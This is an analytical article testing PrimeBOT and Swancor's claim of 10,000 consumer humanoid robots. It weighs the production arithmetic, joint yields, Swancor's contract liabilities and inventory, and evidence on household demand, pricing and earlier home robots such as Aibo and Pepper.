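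Yicai Global's *China’s Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* (2026) names Kunshan Huguang Auto Harness (沪光股份), a listed company that mainly makes car wiring, as a second contract manufacturer alongside Lens. Huguang confirmed this in an exchange notice on 27 October, summarised in 第一财经's *沪光股份：1—10月机器人专用线束业务实现营业收入约961万元* (2026). Huguang assembles whole robots for Swancor, which keeps the patents, the technology and the right to sell the robots.

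Huguang reported revenue of about 2.2 million yuan from this assembly work for January to October. The fee per robot is not public, so the number of robots it assembled can't be calculated from this figure. It would be 4,000 robots at a fee of 550 yuan each, or 1,000 at 2,200 yuan. Huguang also sells wiring and connectors for robots to Swancor and other customers, which brought in about 9.6 million yuan over the same months.

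### Why 240 a day is too few

The 2.5-minute takt time is consistent with the daily capacity of 240 robots. At that rate, producing them takes 10 hours, or one long shift.

The figure of one robot every 2.5 minutes predates the capacity of 240 a day that it seems to confirm. Xinhua published it on 23 September in a video of PrimeBOT's assembly line, *A robot rolls off assembly line every 2.5 minutes* (2026), before mass production had begun. By the company's own account, production started in October at about 10 robots a day, which a line working at that pace would finish in 25 minutes. At the time, the figure was probably a design target or a pace the line could hold for short runs, so it adds little to the evidence for 240 a day.

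The bigger difficulty is with the cumulative totals. The second 5,000 robots took 14 days, which works out at 357 a day.

| Assumption | Robots made | Robots to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 240 a day for 14 days | 3,360 | 5,000 |
| 240 a day for all 37 days | 8,880 | 10,000 |
| A steady rise from 10 to 240 over 37 days | About 4,600 | 10,000 |
| One every 2.5 minutes, day and night, for 14 days | 8,064 | 5,000 |

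The third row is the most realistic version of the ramp PrimeBOT describes, and it accounts for less than half of the robots. The last row shows that the pace itself is fast enough. A line that built a robot every 2.5 minutes for 15 hours a day would reach 357 a day, but the company would then have no reason to advertise a capacity of 240.

On 1 November, Lens told investors that its Kunshan base had reached the scale of a hundred robots a day, according to National Business Daily. A week earlier, Gao had already put PrimeBOT's daily output at more than 200. Lens's plant is only one of PrimeBOT's production bases, and the others are the best explanation for the gap. Lens's phrase is loose and could mean somewhat more than 100, but a listed supplier has little reason to understate its output to investors by half.

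Huguang is the obvious candidate, because its exchange notice shows that it assembles whole robots, and Zhou Ye, the head of its robot plant, spoke at the event for the 5,000th robot. If one plant was making 240 robots a day and Lens another 100, they would together make 340 a day, or 4,760 in a fortnight, which is within 5 percent of the 5,000 PrimeBOT reported. Both rates were probably lower at the start of the fortnight, so the close match may be partly coincidence.

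It is less clear which plant the 240 figure refers to. In a passage about Lens, DoNews gives it as the current capacity of the "Kunshan campus", with 300 as the next target. If the figure is for Lens alone, its plant more than doubled its rate in about a week, which would be fast but possible, since Lens was expecting new equipment. But Huguang has Kunshan in its English name, so the figure could also refer to its plant or to both. If it covers both, the fortnight's total is again hard to explain.

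Robots built before October may account for part of the first 5,000. Gao said it took one month to go from zero to 5,000 after the lines started, or about 167 a day. A steady rise from 10 to 200 a day would average 105, or 3,150 in 30 days. Lens's output could explain some of the difference. But PrimeBOT had robots on an assembly line by 23 September, and customers were receiving them on 1 October, so it must have built some before production increased in October. It has not said whether its 1,200 or so test robots are included in the 10,000.

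PrimeBOT's total of 10,000 is plausible for two or more plants working at the rates their owners describe, and none of this suggests that the company invented it. The popular account, that one line made 10,000 robots in 49 days as its output rose from 10 to 240 a day, is arithmetically impossible.

### Joints as the bottleneck

If each of the Q1's 22 degrees of freedom uses one joint module, 4,000 joints a day are enough for about 182 Q1s, while 240 Q1s would need 5,280.

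The T1 may ease the shortage. It has 16 joints, according to an unverified listing, so 4,000 modules would be enough for 250 T1s. But 4,000 modules would be enough for 240 robots of both kinds only if about nine in ten were T1s, and PrimeBOT has not published what share are.

The cumulative totals raise the same problem. Ten thousand robots need between 160,000 joints (if all are T1s) and 220,000 (if all are Q1s). A line making 4,000 joints every day from 1 October to 8 November would have produced only 156,000. PrimeBOT must have had joints in stock from earlier months or more than one source of them, unless some of the robots' movements use other motors. Keeping a stock would be sensible because joints are small, keep well and are needed in large numbers.

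Lens has also developed an automated line that can make 400,000 joints a year, or about 1,100 a day, enough for 50 Q1s. It is preparing to move the line to Kunshan.

### Why every joint needs its own test

A yield of 97 percent sounds high, but it means that 3 joints in 100 fail their first inspection. If the plant fitted joints without testing them, the chance that all 22 in a Q1 were good would be

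0.97²² ≈ 0.51

so about half of the robots would contain at least one bad joint. At the earlier yield of 81 percent, the same sum gives 0.81²² ≈ 0.01, and only one robot in a hundred would be free of them. The calculation assumes that faults occur independently. In a real factory they tend to come in batches, which would concentrate the bad joints in fewer robots, but unscreened joints would still ruin far too many.

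The 89 percent yield for whole robots is therefore possible only if the plant screens joints before fitting them. Even if joints caused every failure, about 99.5 percent of fitted joints would have to be good. If failures were spread evenly over 300 parts, each part and its fitting would have to be good 99.96 percent of the time. The two yields PrimeBOT reports are at least consistent with each other and with the tests visitors saw.

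Higher volume can increase the number of failures even when yield improves. When the plant made 400 joints a day at an 81 percent yield, 76 failed each day. It now makes 4,000 a day at 97 percent, and 120 fail, so the repair bench is busier than before.

For whole robots, 89 percent means that about 26 of the 240 built each day need rework. If each took a technician two hours, the plant would need six or seven people working full-time on rework. The share needing rework was probably larger early in the ramp, since the company says it has reached 89 percent.

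Swancor's exchange notice gives no yield figure and lists yield fluctuations among the risks. A yield of 89 percent seems good for a complicated product in its second month of mass production, though sending one unit in nine back for repair would be alarming on an established phone line.

### How the ramp could go so fast

PrimeBOT relied on Lens's manufacturing experience instead of building a factory and training a workforce from nothing. Lens prepared the Kunshan base in little more than a month. It already machined small precision parts and ran large assembly lines for the electronics industry, and Jiang says its robot business goes back more than ten years. Lens also makes its own automation equipment, which it says costs less than purchased equipment and fits the product better.

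Huguang contributed methods from the car industry. Zhou said the company had applied its precision manufacturing, mature processes and quality tracking to whole robots, to overcome the industry's long-standing difficulty in moving from prototypes to stable mass production. PrimeBOT's slogan for this approach is "automotive standards, consumer-electronics volume" (车规标准+3C量级), which 金融界 explains as combining car-industry quality control with the precision processes of consumer electronics.

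PrimeBOT's choice of parts also helped. Liu says the company considered at the design stage whether Chinese suppliers could make the core components, so that supply would hold up in mass production. A supplier a few hours away can send a revised part within days while a design is still changing. This advantage is limited because, according to Li Deping's remarks in People's Daily, the industry still lacks common standards for parts and each model needs its own tuning of movement and force. PrimeBOT therefore cannot buy most of a robot ready-made, whereas a phone company can buy many of its components that way.

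The Q1's small size must also help production, although the company presents it mainly as an advantage for families. One worker can lift the 15 kg robot. A full-sized humanoid usually needs a hoist, more floor space and a stronger frame to catch it when it falls during tests. However, Peng Zhihui says the joints and electronics are harder to fit into a small body.

Much of the speed probably came from manual labor. PrimeBOT describes its assembly line as semi-automated, and on 1 November Lens was still waiting for some of its semi-automated and fully automated equipment, so workers must have assembled a good part of the first 10,000 robots by hand. A plant can expand a manual line quickly by adding benches and shifts, but it is harder to keep costs low and quality consistent, which is presumably why Lens wants to automate.

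Production of robot joints rose tenfold in 10 days, doubling about every three days, which is too fast to be the result of workers improving with practice. PrimeBOT more likely switched on machines that were already in place, or added shifts or another supplier.

Lens's next promise was much larger. It told investors that from the following month it would provide capacity for more than 10,000 Q-series robots a month and as many T-series ones. That is at least 667 robots a day, while the near-term target reported by DoNews is 300 a day, or about 9,000 a month, for both series combined. The promise is better read as capacity that Lens will hold ready if orders come than as a production forecast. The two companies also hope to have robots build robots on PrimeBOT's line, but Lens says this depends on a mature process and sufficient scale.

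### The comparison with Tesla's Model 3

DoNews compares PrimeBOT's 49 days with the production ramp of the Model 3, the electric car Tesla began to build and deliver in 2017. Tesla took nearly a year to reach 5,000 cars in a week, which it first did at the end of June 2018.

PrimeBOT, however, has not matched Tesla's weekly production rate. Its best reported fortnight averaged 2,500 robots a week, half of Tesla's rate, and 240 a day would be 1,680 a week. The comparison sets the time Tesla took to reach a weekly rate against the time PrimeBOT took to reach a cumulative total. Tesla's figure also counts cars built in a week, whereas PrimeBOT's 240 a day is a capacity.

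The periods also start at different points. Tesla's year starts with the first production cars and includes all the early production problems. PrimeBOT's 37 days start after its contract factory had finished trial builds and entered mass production, and its 49 days start when sales opened.

A Model 3 also weighs about a hundred times as much as a Q1 and needs a body shop, a paint shop and a large battery pack. DoNews argues that a personal robot is in some ways harder to make, because the car industry has mature standards and the robot industry does not. The lack of standards does add uncertainty, which explains why the yield started low, but it does not make 300 parts harder to assemble than a car. A new phone or robot vacuum would be a better comparison. By the standards of consumer electronics, 10,000 units in seven weeks is a modest number, though the ramp is fast for a walking robot.

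### Durability after the factory

The evidence so far comes from robots that were minutes or hours old. First-pass yield is the share of robots that pass the plant's own tests on the first try, so it depends on what those tests cover. A half-hour run can expose a loose screw, but not a gear that will wear out after a few months or a cable that will break after a year of bending.

PrimeBOT has separate tests for wear. Its standards call for bending the wiring on the order of a million times, testing joint endurance on the order of 100,000 times, and testing modules for impact. Companies normally run such tests on samples because they wear out or damage the parts.

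PrimeBOT does not define the unit in its joint figure, but if it means full movements, a knee would reach 100,000 in only about 28 hours of walking at one stride a second. A Q1 that walked for ten minutes a day would get there in under six months. The joints may well last much longer, because a test standard sets a minimum and "on the order of" could mean several hundred thousand. Without knowing the load and the angle of movement, nobody outside the company can tell how demanding the test is.

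Zhang quotes Liu as calling the output figures "a systematic verification" of the company's manufacturing process, quality management and supply chain. Liu's claim is reasonable for the process and the supply chain, because the plants could not have made thousands of robots without a working process and a supply of parts. Quality management takes longer to verify, and the earliest deliveries to customers were less than six weeks old on 8 November.

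Faster production also means a plant can build more robots with the same fault before anyone notices it. At 240 a day, it makes about 10,000 robots in six weeks, so a fault that takes six weeks to appear could be in all of them.

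## What the 10,000 counts: robots made, delivered and paid for

There is much less published evidence on how many of the 10,000 finished robots people have bought and taken home than on how many the plants built.

A robot can pass through six stages between the end of the line and a settled sale:

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Assembly and factory tests are over | 10,000 robots, by Swancor's count |
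| In stock | Swancor or an assembler still holds the robot | Value of all stock on 30 September, no number of robots |
| Shipped to a dealer | A shop has received the robot for resale | No number |
| Handed to a buyer | The person or school that will use the robot has it | Deliveries since 1 October, no number |
| Kept | The buyer can no longer send it back | No number |
| Booked as revenue | Swancor has entered the sale in its accounts | None by 30 September, a "low share" of revenue by 9 November |

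The announcement covers only the first stage, and the others do not always come in this order. A robot that PrimeBOT sells online to a family does not go through a dealer, and one that a dealer buys can count as revenue before any family has seen it. The return period also varies, because Chinese law gives people who buy most goods online seven days to return them without a reason but provides no such general right for purchases in a shop.

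Fewer than 10,000 robots could have reached their final users by 8 November, because the plants were still making several hundred a day. If a robot takes a week to get from the production line to its buyer, about 2,500 would not yet have arrived, based on the average production rate of the last fortnight. That leaves at most 7,500 delivered. Display models in shops and robots that PrimeBOT keeps for itself would lower that number further.

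News reports often put figures for different stages, such as production and delivery, side by side. Zhang's Global Times article follows PrimeBOT's 10,000 finished robots with a market research firm's figures for the first half of 2026: about 8,400 humanoids shipped by AgiBot and about 5,900 delivered by its rival Unitree. The article gives no shipment figure for PrimeBOT, so readers can't conclude from it that PrimeBOT has overtaken either company.

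### Reservations, deposits and shops

PrimeBOT began taking reservations about four weeks before sales opened, according to a 23 August headline in National Business Daily. 易 (2026) reports in *2万元的人形机器人，正走向iPhone时刻？*, an article for the business site Huxiu, that buyers could order through a WeChat mini-program, the online marketplace Tmall or the video app Douyin, and that 1,000 yuan secured an order.

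A deposit of 1,000 yuan is 5 percent of the basic price, so it shows interest more than a decision to buy. It may also be refundable. The article uses the word 订金, which normally means an advance that the seller returns if the sale is not completed. The word 定金, pronounced the same way, means earnest money, which a buyer who backs out loses. Reporters often confuse the two, so confirming which applies would require PrimeBOT's own terms. If the deposit is refundable, a curious person could reserve a robot in August, try one in a shop in October and cancel at no cost.

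The shops are franchises. Staff in Shenzhen told 易 in September that PrimeBOT did not yet run any itself. It therefore matters whether a robot on a shop floor belongs to PrimeBOT or to the shop's owner, who may already have paid for it.

The store network was also less complete than the company's description suggested. 上纬新材's half-year report, which the board approved on 14 August, lists Shenzhen among seven cities where the company had already set up showrooms. On 20 September, the day sales opened, 易 found a Shenzhen shop still behind white hoardings, and staff expected it to open at the end of the month. PrimeBOT may have had another shop in the city, but the list of seven cities is still poor evidence of how many shops were ready to sell robots.

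The summaries of Swancor's November notices in 金融界 and National Business Daily don't include order or delivery numbers. PrimeBOT presumably has a delivery count, since it reports the percentage of robots their owners use each month and needs a total to calculate it.

### How a sale passes through the accounts

Swancor's accounts contain more evidence, though the figures are in yuan, not numbers of robots. When a customer pays before delivery, the company owes them the goods or a refund, so accountants record the payment as a debt, called a contract liability. It becomes revenue when the customer receives the goods.

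Suppose a dealer pays in advance for one basic robot. For simplicity, this example uses the full retail price of 19,999 yuan, which includes 13 percent sales tax.

1. The dealer pays. Swancor has 19,999 yuan more in cash. It adds 17,698 yuan to its contract liabilities and records the other 2,301 yuan separately as tax.
2. The plant finishes the robot. Swancor's inventory includes what the robot cost to make, but revenue stays the same.
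3. The dealer signs for the robot. Contract liabilities fall by 17,698 yuan, revenue rises by the same amount, and the robot's cost leaves the inventory.
4. A family buys the robot from the dealer. Nothing changes in Swancor's accounts.

The third step follows the accounting policy in the half-year report of Swancor (上纬新材). For sales within China, Swancor books revenue when the buyer, whether a dealer or a direct customer, signs for the goods at the agreed place. According to the report, dealers buy the goods outright.

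Under the general policy, Swancor accounts for a robot sold to a dealer in the same way whether the dealer has resold it to a family or still has it in a warehouse. But Swancor wrote its policies for a group that earned its money from resin, and its robot contracts may differ. For example, if dealers could return unsold robots, Swancor would have to exclude expected returns from its revenue.

The latest accounts also end too early, on 30 September, before PrimeBOT's contract factory began mass production. They cover the money and materials Swancor had gathered in advance but include almost nothing about what happened to the 10,000 robots.

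吕 reports that Swancor had booked no robot revenue by that date. This fits with the first deliveries on 1 October. It also suggests that dealers did not yet own any robots, since Swancor would normally have booked revenue when a dealer signed for one. Any display models in the shops by then were probably on loan.

### Who paid 210 million yuan in advance?

Contract liabilities at Swancor (上纬新材) rose from 4.32 million yuan at the start of 2026 to 188.4 million on 30 June. According to the company's half-year report, advance payments for robots added 185.8 million yuan. With 13 percent tax, this comes to 210 million yuan, the figure Swancor gives elsewhere in the report. A separate balance-sheet item for sales tax not yet due rose from 0.3 million to 24.3 million yuan, about the increase expected from the tax on these payments.

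Customers had paid the money, not just promised it, and Swancor names these payments as a main reason its operating cash flow rose. The parent company, which recorded the advances, received 332 million yuan from customers in the half-year but booked only 170 million in revenue.

Swancor does not name the payers or disclose how many robots they ordered, at what price, or whether they can get refunds. The half-year report says the company expected to recognize all its contract liabilities as revenue during 2026, so the payers were presumably due to receive their robots by the end of that year.

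Dealers are the most likely payers. Families are unlikely to have paid, because on 30 June PrimeBOT had neither opened reservations nor announced a price. Thousands of private orders for different versions would also be unlikely to total exactly 210 million yuan, whereas a few large advances from franchise holders easily could. When Swancor published the report in August, it still gave the total as 210 million yuan "to date", which suggests one round of payments rather than a steady flow of orders.

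Training companies or other bulk buyers may have contributed. 易 found that schools, robotics training centres and developers were interested in robots at this price.

AgiBot's side probably did not provide the money. The half-year report lists what Swancor and its related companies owed each other, including the fee for AgiBot's software licence, but shows no advance payment for robots. The report is unaudited, but leaving out a related-party payment of this size would be a serious error.

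The timing is still odd. In May Swancor said it still had no clear sales plan, yet customers had paid 210 million yuan by the end of June. Swancor may have made the plan in those few weeks, or the dealers may have been more confident about sales than the company's lawyers were.

Little more money came in during the third quarter, when PrimeBOT opened reservations and then sales. Contract liabilities stood at 200 million yuan on 30 September, according to 吕, only about 12 million more than in June, and Swancor had not yet recognised any of the robot money as revenue.

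That increase alone is weak evidence of public demand. Before tax, 12 million yuan could be full payment for about 650 basic robots or some 13,000 deposits of 1,000 yuan. The balance may also leave out some deposits, because Swancor might record refundable ones under another heading, an online marketplace can hold a buyer's money until delivery, and a franchised shop may keep what its customers pay. The 200 million yuan cannot measure the public's response to the launch, because about 93 percent of it was already there in June.

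### Why 200 million yuan does not mean 10,000 sales

Ten thousand basic robots at the retail price of 19,999 yuan each come to 199.99 million yuan, almost exactly the contract liabilities on 30 September. The match is partly a coincidence, because the retail price includes sales tax and contract liabilities do not. Without tax, the robots come to about 177 million yuan.

On the same basis the figures are still close. The customers had paid 210 million yuan with tax, against 200 million for 10,000 basic robots, a difference of 5 percent. But the number of robots behind the payments depends on what the customers were paying for:

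| If the 210 million yuan was | Robots covered |
|---|---|
| The full retail price of basic models (19,999 yuan) | About 10,500 |
| The full retail price of the T1 Pro (29,999 yuan) | About 7,000 |
| A dealer price 15% below basic retail | About 12,350 |
| A 30% advance on basic retail | About 35,000 |

The discount and the advance in the last two rows are illustrative, but both are common commercial terms. Dealers need a margin to cover rent and staff, so they almost certainly pay less than the retail price. Swancor describes the payment as being for goods, but it may also have included a franchise fee or money for spare parts.

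A simpler explanation for the similarity may be that Swancor planned the first batch around what dealers had ordered. The July contract for the 10,000-robot line came just after the advances. If so, PrimeBOT was building robots that dealers had already agreed to take, which is much safer than building them without orders, though the dealers would still have to sell them to the public.

### The stock that built up over the summer

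Swancor's inventory rose by 142.9 percent from the start of the year to 452 million yuan on 30 September. 吕 notes that the company did not break this figure down by business. The half-year figures help to narrow it down, because they show that nearly all of the increase, about 264 million yuan, came in the third quarter. Inventory on 30 June was 187.8 million yuan, hardly more than at the start of the year.

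Robots probably account for most of the increase in stock. Some unsold resin may have piled up, because revenue in the quarter was 18 percent lower than a year earlier. But the group's entire stock in June, mostly resin and its raw materials, was worth less than the increase, so resin stock would have had to more than double to explain it. Meanwhile, PrimeBOT was buying parts for a production line that was about to start.

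Most of this robot stock must have been parts, because production had barely started. If the whole increase was for robots, and each cost no more to make than the basic pre-tax price of 17,698 yuan, the increase was enough for at least 14,900 robots. That would fit a company preparing to build more than its first 10,000.

Swancor had not yet paid for much of this inventory. Its debt to suppliers rose from 273 million yuan in June to 576 million in September, a larger increase than in the inventory.

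If sales disappoint, robot parts are harder to get rid of than resin. A 260-gram joint designed for the Q1, for example, is not much use to anyone else. In its half-year report, 上纬新材 warns that many core robot parts are custom-made and take a long time to order. They could pile up if the design changes, production falls behind or demand shifts, and some could quickly become obsolete.

Finished robots could also be piling up, but the September accounts are too early to show it. The year-end accounts will be a better test. Contract liabilities should fall and robot revenue should appear if the robots are reaching dealers and buyers, while inventory should keep growing if PrimeBOT is building faster than it can sell. But some of the unsold stock may be in a contract manufacturer's accounts instead, depending on who owns the robots until PrimeBOT collects them.

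### The warning on 9 November

The day after the announcement, Swancor issued a risk warning after a steep rise in its share price. According to the fullest summary, 金融界's AI-written brief *上纬新材提示消费级具身智能机器人业务风险* (2026), Swancor told investors that the use of its robots in homes was still at an early stage and that lasting demand from final customers was unproven. Swancor also said it was uncertain whether orders could grow quickly and whether any growth would last, and repeated the previous day's warning that orders might not materialise.

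These warnings are partly routine. A company whose shares have doubled has good reason to calm investors, and listing a risk does not mean that it has happened, so the notice is not evidence that orders were weak. But if Swancor had a large and growing number of firm orders from households, it could have published that number, which would have been more impressive than 10,000 finished robots.

Swancor again said that robots made up a small share of its revenue, as National Business Daily reported the same day in *上纬新材：消费级具身智能机器人业务收入占总营收比例较低* (2026). The wording in the longer summary implies that Swancor had booked some robot revenue by then, and therefore that it recorded its first robot sales after 30 September.

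A "low" share of revenue from robots could mean sales of anywhere from a few hundred robots to all 10,000. If dealers and buyers had signed for all 10,000 at the basic retail price, the robots would have brought in 177 million yuan before tax. Other revenue was 1.209 billion yuan in the first nine months, and at the third quarter's pace it would have grown by about another 177 million yuan by 9 November. Robots would then make up about 11 percent of total revenue, which a company could reasonably call low.

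The Global Times article sounds more confident. Zhang quotes unnamed industry observers who said that companies were now beginning to show they could manufacture robots consistently and get them "delivered reliably". Less than two weeks earlier, in a notice of 27 October that 吕 cites, Swancor had said it was still uncertain whether it could produce the robots at scale, deliver them and sell them.

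The 10,000 count does not show that delivery is reliable, though the observers may still be right. Evidence of reliability would include how many robots arrived on time, how many were damaged in transit, and how many worked when their owners first switched them on. The article includes none of these figures.

### The pressure to book sales by December

Swancor has a strong reason to get dealers to accept robots before the end of the year. A draft staff share plan, described by 吕, requires the new business to bring in at least 25 percent of the company's total revenue in 2026.

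If the resin business earns as much in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, it will earn about 1.6 billion yuan for the year. Robots would then need to bring in about 540 million yuan before tax, which is roughly 30,000 robots at the basic retail price. Advance payments from the first half cover only about a third of that amount. Lower dealer prices would raise the number of robots needed, while sales of the more expensive versions would reduce it.

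At its pace in the two weeks before the announcement, PrimeBOT would have built about 29,000 robots by 31 December. To meet its target, it would therefore have to speed up or sell many of the more expensive versions, and get customers to sign for nearly everything it made. Under Swancor's general accounting policy, a dealer's signature is enough, so robots that left the factory in December could count towards the target before the dealer had sold them.

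## Whether households have a reason to buy and keep one

Dealers will reorder only if families buy the robots already in stock. A family has to be able to afford a robot, have a use for it, and stay interested in it after the novelty wears off. There is good evidence on prices, some on uses, and very little yet on how long the interest lasts.

### What 20,000 yuan buys

The basic Q1 and T1 each cost 19,999 yuan, about $2,900. The Explorer version of the Q1 costs 26,999 yuan and the T1 Pro 29,999. 钛媒体's *启元个人机器人近2万元起售，高配版价格贵于苹果折叠屏手机* compares these prices with those of the iPhone Duo, Apple's folding phone and the most expensive phone it has made, which sells for 15,999 to 26,499 yuan.

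Families who buy phones like that can afford a Q1, but for most others it is a big purchase. Disposable income in Chinese cities averaged about 54,000 yuan a person in 2024, so an urban family of three with average income would spend about an eighth of a year's income on a basic robot. Peng Zhihui, Swancor's chairman, conceded to DoNews that families who have never tried a robot will think hard before spending that much, and said cheaper products would follow.

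Rivals range from toys to machines that cost as much as a car. The prices below come from 易, TechNode, Merritt and 财经故事荟's *启元先手非胜手* (2026), a sceptical column published three days after the launch.

| Robot | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pollen Robotics Microduck | $399 (about 2,800 yuan) | A programmable robot duck, 25 cm tall |
| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 yuan | A 94 cm humanoid that walks, runs, dances and teaches programming |
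| PrimeBOT Q1 and T1 | 19,999 yuan (higher versions 26,999 and 29,999) | Company, English practice and programming; the T1 also films its owner outdoors |
| Unitree R1 Air | 29,900 yuan | An entry-level humanoid, aimed mainly at teaching and research |
| UBTECH U1 | 119,800 to 990,000 yuan | A life-size companion with silicone skin and facial expressions |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 (about 136,000 yuan) or $499 a month | Simple chores, with remote human help for harder ones |

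Renting a NEO for six months, the shortest term available, costs slightly more than buying PrimeBOT's basic Q1. The Q1 compares less favorably with Bumi, which is about as tall and also dances and teaches programming, but costs half as much.

According to 财经故事荟, PrimeBOT is stuck in the middle of this range. Microduck took 10,000 orders in less than a week, because at $399 people will buy a robot out of curiosity. The U1 offers very wealthy people a lifelike companion. The Q1 is too expensive to be an impulse purchase and much less lifelike than the U1.

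The column also reports that PrimeBOT's ordering page had recently added limited-time extras: 30 percent off service cover and accessories, six more months of warranty and a free battery. 财经故事荟 takes this as a sign that buyers were hesitating. It may be, but phone and car makers offer launch extras even when demand is strong, so the offer is weak evidence without order numbers.

### The case for a robot that does no housework

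Peng argues that consumer goods don't have to save work to sell, although the robot industry judges its products by the work they save. Televisions and game consoles did nothing for productivity, yet they became mass products because people enjoyed them. He wants PrimeBOT's robots to be fun first, then useful, and eventually something a family feels attached to.

Cheng reports that Tian Hua, Swancor's chief executive, expects demand to develop in three stages. People first want novelty, such as a robot dancing in a shopping centre, and Tian says most humanoid and four-legged robots are still at this stage. Next they come back for content, such as games or having the robot film them. In the last stage, the robot has lasting value through photography, early education or emotional companionship.

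PrimeBOT is betting that new software will arrive before the owner gets bored. A Q1 can gain an English course or a new character overnight, whereas a robot vacuum does much the same job for its whole life. The company has promised to spend a billion yuan over five years supporting developers and other partners.

Leaving out housework also keeps expectations low. 爱范儿 argues that a robot sold as a housekeeper would raise high hopes and then disappoint.

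Orders for UBTECH's U1 offer some support for Peng's view of what people will pay for. The U1 is sold as a companion and costs at least six times as much as a basic Q1, yet UBTECH had taken 13,361 orders by the launch on 30 June, according to 财经故事荟. The company's finance chief later said it could deliver only 1,500 to 2,000 in 2026, so it is not yet known whether most of those customers will complete the purchase.

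PrimeBOT's customer stories are modest and more convincing than the theory. Liu Dongfang told DoNews about a father who bought a Q1 for outings with his daughter and found that she also liked to talk to it and ask it questions while doing her homework. A high-school student in Beijing connected a Q1 to their own app and the family computer so it could photograph a homework problem, solve it and print an explanation. At the first handover on 1 October, a climber called the T1 the ideal camera operator for indoor climbing, according to 浦东观察's promotional post *从“全球首发”到“首批交付”* (2026).

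In all three cases, the robot is part of something the owner already does regularly. Children have homework every school day, so a robot that helps with it is more likely to keep being used than one that dances. But these are a few stories chosen by the company or told at its event, and the climber had only just received the robot.

The comparison with televisions has a weakness, because PrimeBOT is asking developers to help find the uses that will make people want its robot. A new television could show programmes that broadcasters were already making for millions of viewers, and a new console has games available to buy. DoNews' *个人机器人C端化，一场关于耐心的长期实验* (2026) makes a similar point about the iPhone, which was a phone, a music player and a way to use the internet when it went on sale in 2007, a year before Apple added the App Store.

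Even a company with a huge number of developers can struggle to attract new apps for a device. Apple's Vision Pro headset went on sale in February 2024 with many apps ready, but in the last week of March the research firm Appfigures counted just one new app made only for the headset, according to 财经故事荟.

### What parents, developers and schools want

In September, 易 watched children gather round a Q1 and a T1 as the robots sang and danced in a Shenzhen shopping centre. One parent thought the robot was cute and that a child would like it, but found 20,000 yuan too much for songs, dances and simple conversation. The parent would not buy it as a toy and wanted to see whether it could help with learning.

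Cheaper products already do most of what the robots offer. DoNews pointed out in October that families can practise spoken English on a learning tablet, play music through a smart speaker and film themselves with an action camera. At an exhibition, 易 saw people queue for the Q1's handshake health check. A staff member, asked why anyone would want this when a watch can do it, answered "emotional value".

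The company's entire case rests on that answer. A child may well practise English for longer with a small robot than with a tablet, and if so, the robot's body is worth paying for. PrimeBOT could test this by giving similar children the same lessons on both devices and comparing how long they practise and how much they learn. Without such a test, the parent in Shenzhen has good reason to wait before buying one.

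Developers have a much clearer reason to buy than households. One told 易 that the Explorer version of the Q1 was better value than the basic one because developers could build new applications on it. Humanoids that let a developer control the whole body used to cost several hundred thousand yuan, so 26,999 yuan is a low price to them.

Schools and training centres can also work out what a robot is worth to them, because they charge for robotics courses, enter competitions and can use one robot with many children. The rest of the industry already depends on such buyers. Research and education brought in 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, according to the company's prospectus, as cited by 财经故事荟. Noetix's Bumi costs half as much as a Q1, but the company's founder, Jiang Zheyuan, said that most of its 2026 revenue comes from education and other institutional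 customers.

Noetix's experience is the most useful comparison, and it suggests that PrimeBOT's price alone will not create a household market. If price were the main obstacle for families, Noetix's Bumi, a humanoid priced under 10,000 yuan, should have attracted them. This evidence is not conclusive, because Bumi may have had too few functions or too little publicity, and Jiang's remark was about revenue rather than the number of robots.

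PrimeBOT has not published a breakdown of its buyers. Shop staff told 易 that the company is aiming first at children, at home and at school. Any Q1 bought for a classroom counts towards the 10,000 but is weak evidence of whether families want one.

### What Americans say they would pay

The household demand figures that Chinese commentators quote come from the United States. *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025), by the consulting firm Altman Solon, reports a survey of more than 1,000 American consumers. About 65 percent were interested in owning an advanced home robot, but 69 percent would not pay more than $5,000 and 25 percent would not buy one at any price. It is unclear whether the 69 percent includes the 25 percent.

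A basic Q1 costs well under $5,000, but this is less encouraging for PrimeBOT than it seems because the respondents were thinking of a different machine. The five functions they most wanted were cleaning, security, cooking, laundry and taking in deliveries, and the Q1 was not designed for any of them.

Just over half of the survey's respondents expected such a robot to save them six hours a week or less, and 61 percent would pay at most $14 for each hour saved. Six hours a week at $14 an hour gives the robot a rough value of $4,400 a year, which Altman Solon describes as nearly $5,000.

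师天浩观察 concludes from this that NEO costs four times what it is worth, and that people will pay no more for a home robot than for a refrigerator. But the fourfold figure compares the robot's price with one year of savings. If NEO saved six hours a week and lasted five years, it would pay for itself, leaving aside repairs. The same calculation gives roughly zero savings for the Q1 because it does no housework, so its value has to come entirely from what the family enjoys or learns.

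YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* found lower spending limits. About a third of American adults would spend less than $500, another 20 percent up to $1,000, and 24 percent between $1,001 and $5,000. Among those earning more than $80,000 a year, 38 percent chose the $1,001 to $5,000 range. The Q1's price falls in that range, but some people in it would presumably not spend as much as $2,900.

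The American answers on design favour PrimeBOT. Altman Solon says in *Amazon’s Fauna Deal Confirms Our Humanoid Home Robot Survey Findings* (2026) that its respondents preferred small, soft humanoids such as Sprout, which is about 107 cm tall and whose maker Amazon bought in March. That preference may help a family that already wants a robot choose a Q1 over a larger one.

These results are hard to apply to China, where families spend heavily on education and may value a programming tutor more than Americans do. People also answer surveys about products they have never used. Tian makes the same argument for shops, saying that people who have not experienced what a robot can do at home will rarely order one.

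### What happened to earlier home robots

Companies have sold robots for company and fun since the 1990s, so Peng's theory has some history behind it.

| Robot | Years | Number | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Aibo, a robot dog | 1999 to 2006; relaunched in 2018 | About 150,000 in the first run | Sony dropped it while cutting unprofitable businesses |
| SoftBank Pepper, a wheeled humanoid | On sale to families from 2015; production stopped in 2020 | About 27,000 made | Demand was weak |
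| Jibo, a talking tabletop robot | First deliveries in 2017 | No reliable total | The company failed in 2018, and the servers were due to close in 2019 |

Sony's robot dog, Aibo, is the best precedent for PrimeBOT. It did no housework and cost 250,000 yen at launch, yet the first 3,000 for Japan sold out in about 20 minutes. Some owners became so attached that they held temple funerals for their dogs after Sony stopped repairing them. People can clearly love a robot that has no practical use. But Sony discontinued the first version after seven years, and the 150,000 sold in that time were a small market for a consumer electronics company.

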